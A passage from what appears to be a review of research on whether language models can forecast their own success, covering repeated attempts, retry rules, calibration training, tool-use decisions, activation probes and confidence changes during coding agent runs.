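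*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found that the chance of success varied much more between tasks. Qwen3.8-Max attempted about 3,000 tasks that involve reconstructing a scientific workflow as a program. It solved 22.8% on the first attempt and 27.9% within three. If every attempt at every task had a 22.8% chance of success, it would have solved 54% within three. The total number of successes implies that it solved only about 12% of tasks on each of the two later attempts, but even at those rates, equal chances across tasks would have given 41%. Most of the tasks that the model failed on the first attempt were probably ones it could rarely or never solve.

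Some users need every attempt to succeed. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), models made eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none on all eight attempts, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six on all eight. Gemini would be the better choice for a user who can check each result, and Opus for one who can't.

### Bad luck or inability

After a failure, a model has to judge whether it was unlucky or unable. In the set where half the tasks are impossible and the rest have a 20% chance, each failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After m failures, the probability that the task is solvable is

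0.8^m / (1 + 0.8^m),

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a fifth of that. It falls from 10% at the start to 8.9% after one failure, 4.9% after five and 1.9% after ten. In the set where every task has a 10% chance, it stays at 10% however often the model fails.

Knowing the difference in advance would save a lot of compute. If a model makes up to ten attempts per task in the mixed set and stops at the first success, it averages 7.2 attempts. Skipping the impossible tasks would lower the average to 2.2 without solving fewer tasks.

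Agents can mistake bad luck for a bad decision. In one case from *Lessons from Luck* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max chose the better of two backup tools, which then failed by chance. The model wrote a note recommending the other tool after such a failure. An agent that later read this note started with the worse tool, while an agent that read an irrelevant note started with the better one.

Predicting failure is also easier than predicting whether extra work will fix it. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B attempt 4,181 competition mathematics problems and rate each answer. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. They also predicted, with an AUROC of 0.85, which problems the model would fail at first but solve with a procedure that uses more compute, such as self-correction or a discussion among several agents. But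 these two predictions are nearly the same, because at least one such procedure worked on 83% of the problems the model failed at first.

Using self-correction only when the model's in-advance confidence was below 70% also saved few tokens. With this rule, the model solved 78.0% of a held-out set using 45,000 tokens per problem, compared with 78.5% using 47,600 when it applied self-correction to every problem. None of these procedures is a fresh attempt. A retry can also change other settings, and Sun and colleagues got more from a second attempt when they raised the effort as well.

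### Retrying according to the model's own ratings

In May 2026, Cao and colleagues tested whether a model's self-ratings could be used to decide when to retry. They started with ratings that nine models had given themselves before and after trying to solve 100 problems. For most of the models, these ratings partly predicted success.

These ratings had no consistent relationship with the length of the models' reasoning. Claude models often wrote less when their confidence was high, while several open models wrote more. No model consistently reasoned longer when its confidence was low. Cao and colleagues regard this as a failure to act on self-knowledge. This criticism is only partly fair, because a model with very low confidence may be right to give up early.

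They then built a retry rule for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the nine models whose ratings passed all their tests of discrimination and calibration. It works as follows:

1. The model rates its chance before solving, then solves the problem and rates its answer.
2. A small classifier, trained on the 100 earlier problems, uses the two ratings to decide whether to stop or retry, up to a total of four attempts.
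3. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for those ratings, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to try a different approach.
4. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model reads their reasoning and answers in random order and picks one.

The table compares this rule with other uses of extra compute on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning.

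| Method | Accuracy | Problems with a correct attempt | Average attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 48.3% | 1 | $0.29 |
| Budget forcing with "Wait" | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1 | $0.67 |
| Criticising and revising the answer | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, scoring model chooses | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model reads all | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4 | $1.42 |
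| Retry rule | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The rule was more accurate than making four attempts at every problem and cost about half as much. It helped most on problems where the model had given its first answer a low rating, raising accuracy from 16% to 42%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 55% on problems with middle ratings, but fell from 67% to 64% on those with the highest ratings.

To find out what caused the gain, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the rule on a separate sample of 100 problems.

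| Version | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.0% | 1 |
| Full retry rule | 47.0% | 2.6 |
| Random retries | 45.7% | 2.6 |
| No rating before solving | 45.0% | 2.8 |
| No rating after solving | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| Earlier reasoning shown in full | 40.0% | 3.1 |
| Highest-rated of four attempts | 44.0% | 4 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from directing the retries rather than making more of them. But the full rule beat random retries by only 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 37% to 57%. Running random retries on all 1,859 problems would have been a much stronger test.

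The ratings did help in choosing when to stop. When the rule stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random. This shows that the ratings can identify answers that need no retry, but not that they can predict which failures another attempt would fix.

Cao and colleagues hid the ratings from the model that picked the final answer because ratings barely differed between attempts at the same problem. The typical standard deviation was 0.048 within a problem, compared with 0.270 across problems. The ratings depend mostly on the problem, so they are little help in identifying which attempt succeeded. Choosing the highest-rated of four attempts was no more accurate than making one attempt.

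The low score with earlier reasoning shown in full fits a result from *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), which tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two smaller models succeeded less often when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh, by 6 to 7 percentage points. Attempts that build on earlier ones are not independent, so the usual pass@k formula doesn't apply. A forecast over several attempts therefore has to specify what the model will see when it retries.

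### Predicting pass@k from a sample of attempts

Researchers can predict the benefit of many attempts from the results of a few, without asking the model. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that chances of success vary across tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They fit the parameters to the number of successes and attempts on each task. The predicted average is then

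pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, this simplifies to k/(k + 9), which gives 10% for one attempt, 53% for ten and 92% for a hundred.

Kazdan and colleagues compared such predictions with results from 10,000 attempts per task. Their method was at least as accurate as earlier ones for every model, budget and value of k they tested. It uses most of its attempts on the hardest tasks, because easy tasks provide little information about success at large k.

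The method assumes that attempts are independent and that every task has a nonzero chance of success. If half the tasks are impossible, the fitted curve will still approach 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows, while the true success rate levels off at 50%. No finite sample can rule out the possibility that some tasks are impossible.

These forecasts describe the average over a set of tasks, and they require results from earlier attempts. A model's own forecast could cover a single new task before any attempt. After some attempts, it would be useful only if it were more accurate than an estimate based on counting successes. With the same α and β, that estimate is (1 + s)/(10 + b) per attempt for a task with s successes in b attempts, which is 5% after ten attempts that all failed.

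### Training agreement into confidence

If a model's attempts at a question usually agree, the shared answer is more likely to be right. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to estimate this agreement from a single attempt. The model answers each training question several times and rates every answer by its probability of saying "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Each distinct final answer then gets a score equal to its share of the summed ratings. If the ratings for one answer add up to 6 and those for all answers add up to 8, that answer's score is 75%. Training teaches the model to give this score as its confidence when it sees the answer without the other attempts. The method needs no answer key because the scores come from the model's own answers and ratings.

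Huang and colleagues tested the training on three small models and six sets of questions. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in all 18 combinations of model and question set, in one case from 13.7 to 3.8 points. But in five combinations, confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. For a DeepSeek model on mathematics questions, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

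Training also did little to improve the choice among attempts. With 16 answers per question, a trained Llama model scored 81.0% on mathematics questions by majority vote and 83.6% when the votes were weighted by its confidence. Weighting the same votes by the untrained model's confidence gave 83.4%.

Agreement between attempts shows whether further attempts are likely to change the answer, but not whether they are likely to correct it. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, this training teaches it to be confident in that answer. If its answers vary, the correct one may not be among them. The trained confidence also applies to a finished answer, so it can't replace a forecast.

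### Asking for a forecast over k attempts

No one appears to have published a study that asks a model for its chance of solving a task at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses two similar kinds of question. One asks a model how likely it is to answer correctly, but normally shows it the correct answer first. The other asks how often some feature would appear if the model answered many times. For one programming task, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

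Across the benchmark's nine kinds of question, the best of 18 models scored only 0.147 above simple baselines, such as always predicting the average, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The main comparison used one sample per prompt, so it can't show whether models can predict their success rates over repeated attempts.

A direct test would be to ask a model, before it starts, for its chance of succeeding in one attempt and its chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The prompt would state the thinking budget and explain that each attempt starts afresh. If the first forecast is 10%, the second should be between 10% and 65%. It should be 65% if the model is sure that each attempt has a 10% chance, and close to 10% if the model suspects that the task is either trivial or impossible. An answer outside this range would be inconsistent with the first forecast, regardless of how the model then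 performed.

The experimenter would then have the model attempt each task at least ten times and compare tasks with the same one-attempt forecast. If the model can predict the gain from retrying, it should solve a larger share of the tasks with higher ten-attempt forecasts. With 100 tasks in a group, the measured share solved within ten attempts has a standard error of at most five percentage points.

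The same forecasts imply when to stop. If F(k) is the forecast chance of at least one success in k attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after k failures is

(F(k + 1) − F(k)) / (1 − F(k)).

The experimenter could tell the model only that its attempts had failed, ask for a new forecast, and compare the new forecast with this value. A model that could distinguish bad luck from inability would lower its forecast quickly on tasks it might be unable to solve, and hardly at all on tasks where it had expected most attempts to fail.

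## Access to tools

A tool can turn a task that a model would nearly always fail into an easy one, as running code did for the longest problems in Koplow and colleagues' test. To predict such a gain, a model has to judge whether it needs help, which depends only on the task and its own abilities, and whether the tool will help, which also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

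### Needing help and benefiting from it

If a model succeeds with probability p₀ without a tool and p₁ with it, the benefit of the tool is p₁ − p₀. This can't exceed 1 − p₀, so a model that rarely fails on its own has little to gain. A model that often fails could gain more, but a web search won't help if the fact isn't online or the results are about something else with the same name.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared seven models' results without a tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use. The tool was web search for three sets of questions and a calculator for the other three. For the first two sets in the table, the score is the percentage of an answer's claims that GPT-4o judged correct. For the others, it is the percentage of correct answers. The random column shows the expected score from using the tool equally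 often but on randomly chosen questions. The last column takes the better of the no-tool and forced-tool results on each question.

| Questions and model | No tool | Forced use | Free choice (share of questions with a call) | Random choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing entities, GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 (30%) | 66 | 81 |
| Describing entities, GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 (32%) | 85 | 94 |
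| Real users' questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 53 | 45 | 57 (38%) | 50 | 66 |
| Real users' questions, GPT-5.5 | 85 | 87 | 87 (32%) | 86 | 94 |
| Short factual questions, GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 76 | 76 (100%) | 76 | 79 |
| Short factual questions, GPT-5.5 | 65 | 57 | 66 (49%) | 61 | 76 |
| Word problems with large numbers, GPT-OSS-120B | 66 | 64 | 65 (31%) | 65 | 70 |
| Word problems with large numbers, GPT-5.5 | 72 | 75 | 73 (29%) | 73 | 76 |
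| Multiplication, GPT-OSS-120B | 90 | 100 | 100 (61%) | 96 | 100 |
| Multiplication, GPT-5.5 | 99 | 100 | 100 (66%) | 100 | 100 |
| Squaring long numbers, GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 100 | 99 (97%) | 97 | 100 |
| Squaring long numbers, GPT-5.5 | 81 | 100 | 100 (100%) | 100 | 100 |

On some problem sets, the models chose when to use a tool better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B beat random choice by 6 or 7 points on the first two sets, and GPT-5.5 beat it by 5 points on short factual questions, where forced searching made it less accurate. Neither model beat random choice on the word problems. GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the multiplication problems, although it could solve 99% of them without it.

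Wu and colleagues treat the gap between free choice and the hindsight score as a measure of poor decisions. Part of the gap is luck, as with Sun and colleagues' oracle for effort levels. If searching had no effect on GPT-5.5's descriptions and each score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points, picking the better of the scores with and without searching would add about 8.5 points, roughly the whole gap.

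The entity questions show that needing help and benefiting from a search can be very different. GPT-OSS-120B needed help (it scored below 90% on its own) on 350 of the 500 questions. Searching clearly improved its answers on 154 of those, but made them clearly worse on 48 of the 150 questions where it didn't need help. Asked about "Sky Blue", for example, the model described the colour and every claim was correct. After a search, it described two football clubs instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct. Even if the model had always known when it needed help and searched only then, searching would not have clearly improved its answers on more than half of those questions.

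A calculator can lower a model's accuracy if the model uses it badly. Llama-3.2-3B solved 18% of the word problems without a calculator and 2% with one. Forcing the model to use it corrected 10 answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. When given the choice, the model still chose to use the calculator on 97% of the problems.

Whether a model needs a tool also depends on its thinking budget. Wu and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens, so a model that could have solved a problem with more thinking may count as needing a tool.

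The benefit of a search can also depend on the topic. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast the outcomes of 150 events on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. Searching reduced every model's average squared error overall, but increased it in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, all before the final point.

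Search helped all ten models on economics and sports, but hurt seven on politics and six on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2's error was about the same as the market's without search and 48% larger with it. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each topic has only 30 markets, so the differences between topics are uncertain. The models were also forecasting world events, not their own success. Still, a model that predicted the same benefit from search on every topic would often have been wrong.

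An agent can score highly with a tool without needing it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested two agents that work with images. Of the problems they solved with tools, 93.2% for one agent and 96.0% for the other were also solvable in at least one of two tool-free set-ups. Even if these agents accurately predicted their success with tools, that would be little evidence that they could predict how much the tools helped.

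### When models decide to call a tool

Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, without telling them which tool was available. If a model later called the tool, they took this as a sign that it expected the tool to help. This measure is indirect because a model may call a tool out of habit, and a call doesn't show how much the model expects the tool to help.

Models differed in how well their tool calls matched their stated need for help. GPT-OSS-120B usually called the tool when it had said it needed help. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need for help, and sometimes called a tool after saying it needed none. The wording of the question also changed the answers noticeably.

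When Wu and colleagues repeated the entity test with a different search engine, GPT-OSS-120B's choices about when to search were better than random but far from ideal. Searching would have helped on 55% of the questions where the model chose to search, compared with 26% of those where it didn't. The model did not search on more than half of the questions where searching would have helped.

Models were worse at rationing their calls. Wu and colleagues gave them a total budget for all the questions and a price per call. When the prompt stated how many calls remained, most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they tended to overspend. When they had to work out the remaining number themselves, none controlled how many calls it made. The models also did poorly at choosing the questions where a call would help most, though this comparison is harsh because they saw the questions one at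 a time and couldn't know whether a better use for a call would come later.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of need. They counted a model as needing a tool for a question if it failed even once in ten attempts without tools. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on 817 factual questions, with a search tool.

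The models' decisions disagreed with this measure of need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the arithmetic problems it could reliably solve alone, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it on 75% of the arithmetic problems where it needed help.

These rates overstate how much the mistakes matter in practice. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so many problems that the model almost always solves count as needing a tool. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure whether using the tool led to a correct answer. In addition, an unnecessary call to a free calculator may do almost no harm.

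Models may be especially poor at recognising tasks they can do without tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of agents' decisions about tools, found that all the models it tested were much worse at these decisions when tasks relied on their internal abilities.

### Reading need from the model's activations

A probe can often predict whether a model needs a tool better than the model's own statements do. In Wu and colleagues' tests of six open models, the probe did better for most of the models on the entity questions and word problems, and its advantage was largest for smaller models. GPT-5.5 was not tested this way because a probe requires access to the model's internals.

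On average, the probes predicted benefit less reliably than need. Across six models and three sets of search questions, the average AUROC was 0.68 for need and 0.63 for benefit. Giving the model a description of the search tool lowered the average for benefit slightly, to 0.61. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, however, the probe predicted benefit better than need. Wu and colleagues suggest that benefit is harder to predict because the activations contain no information about what a search will return.

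Some of the information about when a search is needed seems to come from the model itself. On the entity questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 78 when a probe was used to decide when it should search. It scored 71, with about the same number of searches, when the probe was replaced by a separate classifier trained only on the text of the questions.

But a probe does not always make better decisions than the model. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS-120B scored 76 when a probe had it search on 72% of these questions, and 72 when it chose for itself and searched on 30%. Much of that gain came from searching more often. When searches were limited to 20% of the questions, the model's own choices scored 68 and the probe's scored 66. For the other five models, the probe scored 1 to 3 points higher under this limit, but it could rank all 500 questions before using any searches, while the models' searches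 counted toward the limit in the order the questions arrived.

Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference between what a probe could predict and what the model did. Their probes predicted the need for a tool fairly well on arithmetic and less well on factual questions. When the models were asked directly, their yes-or-no answers on arithmetic had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.23 with actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers indicated no need for a tool on any factual question.

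Cheng and colleagues then used the probe to force or block each tool call. The table shows how often the resulting decisions were wrong, either because the model called a tool it didn't need or because it didn't call one it needed, on questions not used to train the probe. The "never calling" column is the share of all questions on which the model needed a tool.

| Model and questions | Model's own decision | Never calling | Following the probe |
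|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

Following the probe worked best in every case. But for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, never calling the calculator would have removed most of the mismatch, so most of the improvement there didn't require knowledge of individual problems.

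Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the probe was right and the model's action was wrong. This is partly because they trained the probe to predict need, so the more accurate it is, the more of the model's mistakes will be classified as failures to act. The probe might also succeed by detecting long expressions and large numbers, even if the model doesn't represent its own limits. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. Their results show that the activations contain useful information about when a tool is needed, but not that the model knows it needs one.

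*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar benefit from starting the model's response in line with a probe's prediction. This gave a better balance of accuracy and tool use than prompting the model or having it reason first.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models need to be aware of their own uncertainty even when they can look things up, because this awareness should determine when they search and how much they trust the results. Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that this awareness would not be enough on its own, because it would do more to help a model judge whether it needs a tool than how much the tool would help.

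### Confidence after searching or running code

Using a tool can change a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that web search increases models' overconfidence and a code interpreter reduces it. Their first experiment used only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. They tested it without tools, with a prompt to use tools, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use them.

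They measured confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong, so the results don't show how confidence changed on correct answers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on all questions, followed by average confidence on the shared errors.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 87.9% | 34.3%, 90.1% | 43.1%, 94.8% |
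| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 85.9% | 22.4%, 91.1% | 27.4%, 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 96.8% | 4.4%, 91.5% | 18.2%, 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7%, 96.8% | 5.8%, 90.4% | 19.8%, 87.9% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 97.1% | 48.6%, 91.3% | 77.0%, 89.0% |

Confidence on the shared errors rose with search and fell with code in every row. Search did not necessarily widen the overall overconfidence gap, though. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia-like questions, confidence on the errors rose by 7 points while accuracy rose by 28.

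A rough estimate suggests that the gap on those questions shrank from about 72 points without tools to 52 after training with search, while the gap on HotpotQA changed little, from 67 to 69 points. This estimate assumes that the model was about as confident on all its answers as on the shared errors. The assumption seems reasonable for the trained version, because Xuan and colleagues report expected calibration errors on all answers that are close to the estimated gaps, at 52.8 points on Natural Questions and 69.9 on HotpotQA. They don't report that error for the version without tools.

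By the same estimate, prompting the model to use code widened the gap on all three sets of mathematics problems, because accuracy fell more than confidence. On MATH-500, the gap would have grown from 34 to 43 points. It shrank only after training, to about 12 points on MATH-500 and 69 on AIME 2024. Training changed the model as well as its use of the tool, so the improvement isn't due to the code interpreter alone.

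Xuan and colleagues suggest that search inflates confidence because it nearly always returns something, relevant or not, while faulty code often produces an error message. This is plausible, but they tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference between the tools could also come from the kind of question. Deliberately returning irrelevant search results, or hiding the error messages from code, would test the explanation more directly.

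### Training a search agent to report its confidence

Xuan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make agents' confidence more accurate. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1. An earlier method gives the reward c − (q − c)². A wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing under this rule, and neither does a right answer with zero confidence. Xuan and colleagues' version keeps the two apart:

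- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²);
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q².

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the agent's stated confidence affects its reward. If both equal β, an agent maximises its average reward under either rule by stating its true chance of being right, p. Its average reward is then p² under the earlier rule and p + βp² under the new one. In training, the earlier rule therefore gives little reward for improving on questions the agent usually fails. Raising its chance of being right from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to the average reward, compared with at least 0.05 under the new rule.

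This may explain why the earlier rule often lowered accuracy. On Natural Questions, it reduced the 3-billion-parameter agent's calibration error from 52.8 to 9.1 points, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the new rule, the error was still 30.3 points, but accuracy rose to 45.5%.

The next table shows results on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that the agents had not trained on. It compares ordinary search training, which rewards correct answers in the right format, with the new rule.

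| Agent | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% → 36.6% | 61.0 → 19.2 points | 0.70 → 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 40.9% | 44.1 → 15.0 points | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% → 41.8% | 28.7 → 10.6 points | 0.87 → 0.93 |

The rise in AUROC shows that the agents became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just less confident overall.

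A better search tool had an effect of similar size without any calibration training. These agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the 3-billion-parameter agent with ordinary training searched the live web instead, its accuracy on the same questions rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, its overconfidence gap at that accuracy can't exceed 23.8 points. How overconfident a search agent appears therefore depends heavily on how often its searches find the answer.

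The training worked less well on hard mathematics. On AIME 2024, the calibration error of an agent with a code interpreter fell only from about 69 to 57 points. In all these tests, the agents rated answers they had already produced, so the results don't show whether the training would improve a forecast made before using a tool.

### Forecasts with and without a named tool

No one appears to have published a test in which a model predicts its chance of success on the same task with and without a specific tool before using that tool. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks from the instructions alone, but they don't also estimate their chance without the command line. Barkan and colleagues collected forecasts after each tool call, but the models always had the same tools available.

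*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) comes closer. It gives a model the same question with different amounts of evidence and asks it each time to estimate its chance of answering correctly. It then compares these estimates with the success rate over ten answers, all with thinking switched off. But the evidence is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to predict what a search would find.

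Results on other kinds of help suggest that forecasting the benefit of a tool would be difficult. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of its own mathematics answers predicted failure well but were less useful for identifying which problems needed a particular kind of help. The AUROC was 0.73 for problems that the model first solved when separate agents planned, carried out and reviewed the work, and 0.76 for those it solved only through a discussion among several agents. When the model chose the procedure itself, it picked one that used more computation than necessary on 33% of problems and one that was too weak on 18%.

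In a direct test, an experimenter would ask a model for its chance of success with no tools, with a calculator and with web search, in separate conversations and with the same thinking budget. The experimenter would then run each task many times under each condition, including without tools when the task seems to require one. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents sometimes completed tasks after the experimenters had removed essential tools. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had given the answer without calling any of the required tools, possibly because it had memorised the answer.

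The experimenter should also compare questions of the same kind on which the model has the same success rate without the tool. Otherwise, a model could seem to foresee a tool's benefit just by recognising hard questions, which leave the most room for improvement, or by knowing that calculators help with arithmetic. Suppose a model without search answers 20% of the questions correctly in each of two equally large sets of obscure factual questions, and search raises this to 90% in the first set but doesn't help in the second. A model that can judge only its need for help would forecast the same gain for both sets, so a larger forecast for the first would suggest that it can also judge when search helps.

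## Revising the forecast while the work goes on

Once a model starts working, it gets evidence that was not available for any forecast made beforehand. An approach may fail, a test may pass, or the model may use half its budget without making progress. A model that used this evidence well could abandon hopeless runs early and stop thinking once it had the right answer.

### How a good forecast moves

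As a good forecaster works, its forecasts become more certain on average. They tend to rise on tasks it will solve and fall on tasks it won't. But the forecaster can't predict which way its own forecast will move. If F₀ is its forecast now and F₁ is a later forecast of the same outcome, then

E[F₁ | what the model knows now] = F₀.

The average of a model's possible later forecasts should equal its present one. If a model predicts that it will be 80% confident in ten minutes, it should already be 80% confident. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states this rule for beliefs in general, and statisticians call a sequence that obeys it a martingale.

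Suppose a model gives itself a 60% chance of success. Halfway through, it is equally likely to have found a promising approach and forecast 90%, or to be stuck and forecast 30%. The average is still 60%. If these forecasts are accurate, the halfway forecast averages 75% on tasks the model goes on to solve and 37.5% on tasks it fails.

The size of the changes matters too. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a rational forecaster's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and the uncertainty of a forecast p is p(1 − p). In the example, uncertainty falls by 0.09, from 0.24 to an average of 0.15, which equals the square of the 30-point change. A forecast that starts at 70% and swings between 70% and 30% five times has a movement of 0.8, although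 its initial uncertainty was only 0.21. That can happen by chance in a single run, but a forecaster that averages this much movement is overreacting.

A predictable rise in confidence therefore means that the earlier or the later forecast is wrong. If average confidence on 100 tasks rises from 60% before the work to 80% after it, the two averages can't both match the share of tasks solved. The rise alone doesn't show which is wrong. A lack of drift doesn't show that forecasts are good either, since a model that always forecasts 70% never drifts.

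The rule applies only to forecasts of the same outcome. A model's confidence in its current answer should usually rise as it thinks, because later answers tend to be better. The experimenter also has to keep finished runs in the average. If easy problems finish first, the average forecast for the remaining runs should fall even when the average across all runs doesn't drift.

Language models can break the rule even without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities it gave the options shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled.

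Step-by-step reasoning also produces predictable changes in belief. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models reason about future events, disputed opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. A judge model rated the belief expressed at each step. The researchers then regressed the next change in belief on the current belief, which should give a slope of zero. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On event forecasting it averaged 0.037, so a 50-point difference between two beliefs would grow by about 2 points per step. Set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to produce less accurate forecasts.

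This score can't detect every kind of drift. For example, a model that became ten points more confident on every question would have a slope of zero. The study also measured beliefs about the world, so it doesn't show how models revise forecasts of their own success.

### Coding agents before, during and after a run

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) reports forecasts made at several stages of the same coding runs. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. At each stage, a separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. This copy could read the code but not run or change it.

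Before the run, the forecaster had only the task and the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, it was also given the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt to look for bugs before giving a probability. The table shows the average forecasts.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | After looking for bugs |
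|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Nearly all of these averages were far too high. Gemini's forecasts for finished patches were the furthest off, averaging 77% when its actual success rate was 22%. Its forecasts before starting the work averaged 99%.

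The average forecasts also fell during the run, then jumped once the patch was finished, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%. This may be partly because forecasters during the run were asked about signs of confusion, while the final reviewer saw the finished patch but not the struggle to produce it. The jump therefore doesn't show a single agent revising its forecast. When Barkan and colleagues had agents forecast during their own work, the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

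Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished patch. The AUROC was 0.62 for forecasts and 0.58 for reviews with GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 with Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 with Gemini. None of these differences is statistically significant. All three models show the same pattern, but they worked on the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would give.

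Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how difficult the task is. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early forecaster gave it a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

Drops in confidence during runs were mostly uninformative. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but average forecasts for eventual successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other. A good forecaster's averages would have moved apart. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). Stopping runs whenever confidence dropped would have ended many that were going to succeed. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC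 rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error from 42 to 30 points for GPT, from 66 to 53 for Gemini and from 37 to 24 for Claude. It also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being correct to a one-line fix that failed. The reviewer looking for bugs gave the fix 25% after it found that a later function would still leave out the new field.

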